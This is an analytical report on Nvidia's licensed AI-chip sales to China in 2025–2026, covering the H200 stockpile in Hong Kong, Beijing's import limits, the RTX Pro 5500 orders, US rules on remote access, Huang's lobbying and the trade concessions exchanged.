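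### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, according to two unnamed people quoted by Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips by then, according to one person, but Beijing had not approved imports in large volumes. Neither Nvidia nor the Chinese ministries responded to Reuters.

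The Hong Kong stockpile is within the possible American allowance of a million chips, but it is at least three times the number Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve in July. Even if Beijing had approved that many and they had all come from the stockpile, more than 400,000 chips would have stayed in Hong Kong.

On 17 November, Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-center products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She added that "we are no longer shipping" such products to China and that Nvidia's forecast included none.

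The sales made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, but were almost fifty times the H20 sales of a year earlier. Nvidia had assumed no such revenue from China in its August forecast for the quarter, so a forecast of zero doesn't reliably mean that nothing will be sold. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the same assumption for the quarter that ends in January 2027, this time with a statement that shipments had stopped.

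$2.4 billion seems too little to have paid for the stockpile. It comes to $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, less than half the price of the much weaker H20. Nvidia did not give a unit price, but Reuters' source said that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne converts that to 1.15 million Singapore dollars, which is about $920,000, or $115,000 per chip, at the exchange rate in its *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

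| Assumed price of one H200 | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $115,000 (unofficial price, October 2026) | about 21,000 | $69 billion |
| $38,000 (unofficial price a year earlier) | about 63,000 | $23 billion |
| $10,000 (low end of the H20's 2025 price) | 240,000 | $6 billion |

The first two prices are probably higher than what Nvidia charged, because a server contains more than its AI chips and the sellers were charging extra while supply was scarce. The third is almost certainly too low, but even at that price, 360,000 of the chips would remain unpaid for.

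The number in the middle row is close to the reported deliveries. Six companies with 10,000 chips each would have 60,000. The $2.4 billion might therefore be mostly for chips that entered the mainland, and Nvidia's reported sales to China might exclude most of the stockpile.

Earlier sales do not explain the gap. In mid-July, less than two weeks before the quarter began, Kessler described the shipments as tiny. The Reuters report came twelve days after the quarter ended, so for later sales to explain the gap, several hundred thousand chips would have had to arrive in that time. Alternatively, Nvidia or its distributors might still own many of the chips, some might have reached Hong Kong outside the licensed arrangement, or Reuters' sources might have overestimated the number.

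Nvidia's regional revenue figures don't show whether Chinese companies stopped buying its chips. Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where its direct customer has its headquarters, even if the chips are shipped or used elsewhere. If a Taiwanese manufacturer bought chips, built them into servers and shipped the servers to a Chinese company, Nvidia would count the sale as Taiwanese. Kress's figure is more useful because it covers products shipped to China, but she didn't say how many chips it included or whether it counted shipments to Hong Kong.

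The full quarterly report might have helped, but on 4 December Nvidia said it would file it late and disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls, according to *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026). The company said the weaknesses had not caused errors in its past financial statements. Nvidia is also checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). It is unclear whether any of those shipments were H200s for China.

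Kress did not explain why shipments had stopped or whether they might resume. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that they ended despite US approval. Beijing's restrictions are one plausible reason, since a warehouse already held 600,000 chips and sending more would have served little purpose. Pressure in Washington is another. The US government had issued new export rules the day before the halt, and Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls and national security on the day of the halt.

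### Why companies ordered millions of a weaker card

The RTX Pro 5500 was less powerful than the H200 but did not depend on the same licensing arrangement. MIIT reportedly signalled its approval in September 2026, a year after the CAC had told companies to cancel their RTX Pro 6000D orders. Two people told Reuters that by 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, for a total of over $35 billion. Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million.

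Nvidia had not yet started supplying the card. It had told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

Nvidia also warned that it might not fill the orders. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. At that rate, the three largest buyers would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion, and all Chinese customers together would get 300,000 to 600,000, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion.

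Another source said Nvidia could supply at most three million cards worldwide in 2027. Even if Nvidia sent all of them to China, it could fill only half the orders. Two sources expected Nvidia to use much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next platform for large data centers.

The order total probably overstates how many cards the companies would use. A buyer that expects to receive only a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and none of the reports mentions advance payments. But even 300,000 cards would be far more than the "tens of thousands" of RTX Pro 6000Ds that companies had talked about ordering in 2025.

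The two cards had similar roles, and the newer one cost at least 40% more than the highest price Reuters' sources had forecast for the RTX Pro 6000D. According to Stan, Chinese companies had shown little interest in the older card because they hoped Washington would soon allow something better. By October 2026 that hope had faded, and they were still short of computing power. Lukewarm demand in 2025 therefore reflected what companies expected to be able to buy next as well as the chip's quality. Beijing was also discouraging purchases then, so it is hard to separate its influence from the companies' own reasons for not buying.

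The companies planned to use the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference. In July, Beijing had reportedly wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. If MIIT did approve the purchases, officials had probably concluded that Chinese chipmakers could not supply enough chips, even for the work Beijing most wanted to reserve for them. The memory shortage and Huawei's rising prices also suggest that Chinese chips were in short supply. Officials may also have had little to lose by approving the purchases, since Nvidia couldn't deliver most of the cards.

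### Buying unofficially and renting abroad

Some buyers bypassed both governments' restrictions. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they gave no numbers. Sellers also offered servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, at more than 20 million yuan each, over three times the price of an H200 server. These are asking prices from a single source, but a threefold rise in a year for a server built around an older chip suggests a serious shortage.

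Renting was the easier way to use Nvidia's best chips. A Chinese company could pay for computing time in a data center in a country such as Malaysia and train or run its AI models over the internet. The chips never entered China, so the company did not need Beijing's permission to import them, and it could use chips that the United States would not let Nvidia sell to China.

In November 2026 both Nvidia and the US government restricted Chinese companies' rental of Nvidia chips through overseas cloud providers. Nvidia imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Chinese customers could presumably still take up to 49% of a partner's capacity, so a data center that had rented mainly to them would have to find other customers.

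The US rule that took effect on 19 November went further. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Second Order by TKN describes a licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

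The effect on Chinese AI companies could be large. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

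## What did Nvidia lobby for, and what can US concessions achieve?

Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell stronger chips to China, and Trump granted much of what it wanted. He allowed H20 sales to resume in July 2025 and agreed to H200 sales in December. Officials who supported the sales expected them to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and to hold back Huawei. Beijing's refusals undermined that plan, because an export license has little effect if the buyer's government blocks the purchase. The refusals also kept most of the licensed chips out of Chinese data centers, so China gained much less computing power than critics of the sales had feared.

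### Huang's campaign in Washington

Huang argued his case directly to Trump, at first without success. He attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in early April 2025. NPR reported that the White House shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner, but the government imposed the licence requirement anyway.

Huang's later meetings with Trump went better. They met at the White House on 10 July, five days before Nvidia announced the H20's return. They met again on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences two days later, according to the Financial Times. A meeting on 3 December came five days before Trump announced the H200 decision. In May 2026 Huang joined the president's delegation to Beijing. The timing suggests that this access helped, but Trump was also negotiating with China throughout, and some of his advisers already favoured the sales.

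Huang publicly argued that export controls were helping Huawei. He told investors in May 2025 that China would have AI with or without Nvidia, and that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". He once called being a China hawk "unpatriotic", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026).

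Nvidia also lobbied Congress in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers first, and Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three other export-control measures to the next defence bill. By September, Nvidia and its American rival AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

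Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). The board had just opened an investigation after news reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, a claim Beijing called unsubstantiated. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said input from senior US officials had left the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump had joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang, according to a Semafor report cited by Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

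Despite his support, Trump left in place the tighter export controls that Huang's allies had spent months lobbying against, according to the Post report in Political Wire. Nvidia's new board committee on national security and export controls may also constrain the company somewhat. Its three members are all independent directors, and Nvidia said that its trade compliance team would report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. None of the committee's announced duties concerns lobbying.

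### What Nvidia stood to gain

Nvidia's annual report for the year that ended in January 2025 shows $17.1 billion of sales billed to mainland China and Hong Kong, or 13% of its revenue, down from 26% three years earlier. After the H20 restriction of April 2025, Nvidia told investors to expect about $8 billion less revenue in the following quarter.

Huang thought the potential market was much larger. According to Axios, he told investors in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products, and that this could grow by 50% a year. On that estimate, the market would be worth $75 billion in 2026. That is about two months of Nvidia's sales at the pace of the quarter that ended in October 2026, when its total revenue was $115.8 billion.

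By then Nvidia was growing quickly with hardly any licensed data-center sales to China. Its forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter included no such sales, according to secwatch.observer. Because manufacturing capacity was already limiting its supply of the RTX Pro 5500, more sales to China might have meant fewer sales elsewhere.

Nvidia may have more at stake in the long term. If Chinese developers spend years improving software for Huawei's chips, Huawei could eventually offer customers in other countries a real alternative to CUDA. Huang argued that losing China would hurt American leadership, but it would also hurt Nvidia's market share.

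### The argument for making China dependent

Huang, Lutnick and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, each made parts of an argument with four steps:

1. Beijing lets Chinese companies buy American chips.
2. These purchases take revenue and practical experience away from Chinese chipmakers.
3. Chinese developers keep building on Nvidia's software, so switching becomes more expensive.
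4. The United States earns money from the sales and can threaten to stop them.

Huang stressed developers, saying in the May 2025 earnings call that half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that the platform that won there was "positioned to lead globally". Lutnick, in the CNBC interview that offended Beijing, said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build so that Chinese companies kept buying. Sacks, who was more concerned with Huawei, told Bloomberg Television in July 2025 that selling a weaker Nvidia chip could deprive Huawei of a huge home market, which it could otherwise use to expand and compete abroad.

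The approach requires a chip good enough for Chinese companies to prefer it to Huawei's, but not good enough to help China catch up in AI. As Huawei improves, the United States has to keep raising the limit or lose Chinese customers. The threat to stop sales is also hard to use more than once. Washington had cut off the H20 in April 2025, which gave Beijing a good reason not to rely on the chip three months later.

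### Why critics expected the sales to help China more

Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned Lutnick in a letter on 29 July 2025 that the H20 would help Chinese researchers build more powerful models and compete with American ones (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025). She said DeepSeek had used H20s to develop its leading model. But DeepSeek had reported using H800s for V3, so the example supports her general point about weakened chips better than her claim about the H20.

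Shaheen asked Lutnick how the administration would ensure that developers relied on American technology, and did not reject that aim. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, had also objected that July, telling Lutnick that the H20 was far better than anything China could make itself and would substantially boost the country's AI development.

How much Nvidia's sales help China depends partly on how many chips China can make itself. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year, falling to 2% in 2027. A moderate share of Nvidia's output would therefore add substantially to China's computing power.

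It also matters whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or lack chips to sell. Suppose buyers prefer imports, and count everything in units of computing power:

domestic sales lost = imports + domestic output − demand (or zero, if the result is negative)

If companies want 100 units and Chinese factories can make 60, the factories still sell all 60 when companies import 30, and China has 90 units instead of 60. If the factories can make 90, the same imports reduce their sales by 20 and add only 10 to the country's total. The dependence argument holds only in something like the second case, where imports take sales from Chinese factories.

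In 2026, Nvidia's sales in China would probably not replace Huawei's, because Huawei's memory shortage and price rises suggest that it could sell whatever it made. The summer of 2025 is less clear. Regulators were then pressing reluctant companies to use Chinese chips, so an H20 sale might have replaced a Huawei sale.

Huawei can lose feedback from demanding customers even when an imported chip doesn't take a sale from it. This is probably the strongest remaining part of the dependence argument, but Beijing can limit the loss with its quotas for Chinese chips.

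### What Beijing's instruction did to both arguments

The September instruction contradicted the assumption that Beijing would let companies buy the chips. Huang more or less conceded this when he said in response that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. The chips can't take business from Huawei, keep developers on CUDA or earn the US government money unless companies buy and install them.

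In December 2025, days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. He said the plan had been to take sales from Huawei, and that the Chinese government had figured that out.

Beijing's restrictions also complicate the critics' case, because they make the number of chips licensed a poor guide to how many reach Chinese data centers. In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the main figures. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to export 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and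 the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Tencent could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000. All three are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military.

Nvidia accounted for almost 580,000 of the approved chips, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That leaves about 300,000 for AMD. But the records list the entries as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Reported deliveries suggest that about 60,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, or about a tenth of Nvidia's approvals.

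The Commerce Department had been in more of a hurry than Beijing. Three people told The Information that Kessler, the department's export-control chief, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Critics can still object to US licences for chips that China has not let in, because the licences in effect gave Beijing a reserve of computing power. Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong if China's own factories fell behind or the United States threatened new restrictions.

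### Too weak and too late, or never likely to work?

Supporters of the sales can reply that Washington never tested their approach fairly, since the H20 was a weakened chip and Washington had already blocked its sale once. Huang told reporters at the Capitol in December 2025 that Nvidia could no longer offer China degraded chips because "they won't accept that". Nvidia had dominated the Chinese market before the controls began, so it might have kept more customers if it had offered a better chip earlier.

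The H200 was a partial test of this, and Beijing held back most of the shipments even though the chip was much stronger. The H200 was already an older chip when it arrived, so supporters could make the same argument for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But a better chip would also have threatened Huawei more, giving Beijing more reason to limit it.

Critics say Beijing will buy what it needs and keep the rest of the market for its own companies. Later evidence mostly supports them. Officials reportedly made exceptions where Chinese chips fell short, first with the H200 for training and then with the RTX Pro 5500 for inference. If Beijing limits imports to roughly the demand that Chinese chipmakers can't meet, American chips add to China's computing power and take few sales from Huawei.

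Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia, especially for the most advanced training. This gives the United States some leverage, which comes mainly from the quality of Nvidia's products and the shortage of good alternatives. The export concessions of 2025 added little to it.

In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a piece for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. They wrote a week after the Commerce Department restricted remote access to Nvidia's chips. That restriction also poses a problem for the dependence argument, because renting chips abroad kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's software even when Beijing blocked imports.

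### How much money did the US government get?

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, which for Nvidia meant the H20. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had negotiated him down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete.

The legal basis for the US government's revenue share was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing export licences. In its quarterly report that August, Nvidia said officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. The later 25% charge on the H200 was an import tariff instead.

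Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that putting a price on security concerns signaled to China and American allies that US security principles were negotiable "for the right fee".

The fee turned out to be small. Nvidia had sold $50 million of H20s under licence by late 2025, and 15% of that is $7.5 million. If it applied to their full value, a 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales a year later would have raised about $600 million, roughly what the federal government takes in every hour. A 15% share would have been worth $7.5 billion a year if China had become the $50 billion market that Huang described, but Beijing's restrictions kept sales far below that.

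### What did Washington get from Beijing?

Shaheen objected mainly that the administration had eased the H20 control "seemingly without securing anything in return". In her letter, she named possible demands, such as concessions on critical minerals or on China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine. She noted that China had tightened export controls on electric-vehicle battery technology on the same day. She asked Lutnick what the administration had sought and what it had secured.

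Administration officials said they had traded the H20 for rare earths, metals needed for magnets in motors, electronics and weapons. China dominates their processing and had restricted exports in April 2025. Lutnick linked the two publicly, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London. But in June, after those talks, Bessent had told Congress that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

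Both governments acknowledged a broader exchange. In late June, China's commerce ministry said it would review and approve exports of controlled goods and the United States would lift a series of restrictions in return. Washington soon lifted its limits on chip-design software. Shaheen said the United States had received nothing for that step, which seems too harsh given the ministry's statement. However, the ministry did not mention the H20 in that statement.

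| US concession | What the United States received | Evidence of an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip-design software lifted, July 2025 | Chinese approvals for exports of controlled goods | Statements from both governments about a wider deal |
| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Rare-earth magnets, according to Lutnick | US officials' remarks, with no published text |
| Blacklist extension suspended, November 2025 | A suspension of China's newest rare-earth controls | A White House fact sheet listing both |
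| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | A 25% charge on the chips | Trump's announcement, which named no Chinese commitment |

The November 2025 agreement is the clearest case of China making concessions in return for the United States easing an export control. The United States suspended a rule for one year that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced in October. The White House also said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. The agreement did not cover sales of Nvidia's AI chips.

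Access to those chips may be worth less to Beijing in a negotiation because it wants to limit Chinese companies' purchases of them. The concessions might have improved relations in ways that no agreement records, but that is hard to measure. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said that Chinese officials see a direct relationship with Trump as their most effective channel of influence, according to *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). He expected Huang's return to reinforce that view but not to change the course of trade talks much.

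Congress may soon restrict what Trump can offer. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Warren, who is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, called Huang's reinstatement "reckless". Three Republican House committee chairmen said the reinstatement did not settle their security concerns. Moolenaar had already rejected trading the best chips when he welcomed the November rule on remote access. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that they are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

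On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three export-control bills to the defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If the act becomes law, the best Nvidia data-center chip that Trump could offer Beijing would probably be the H200, which Beijing has already been limiting.
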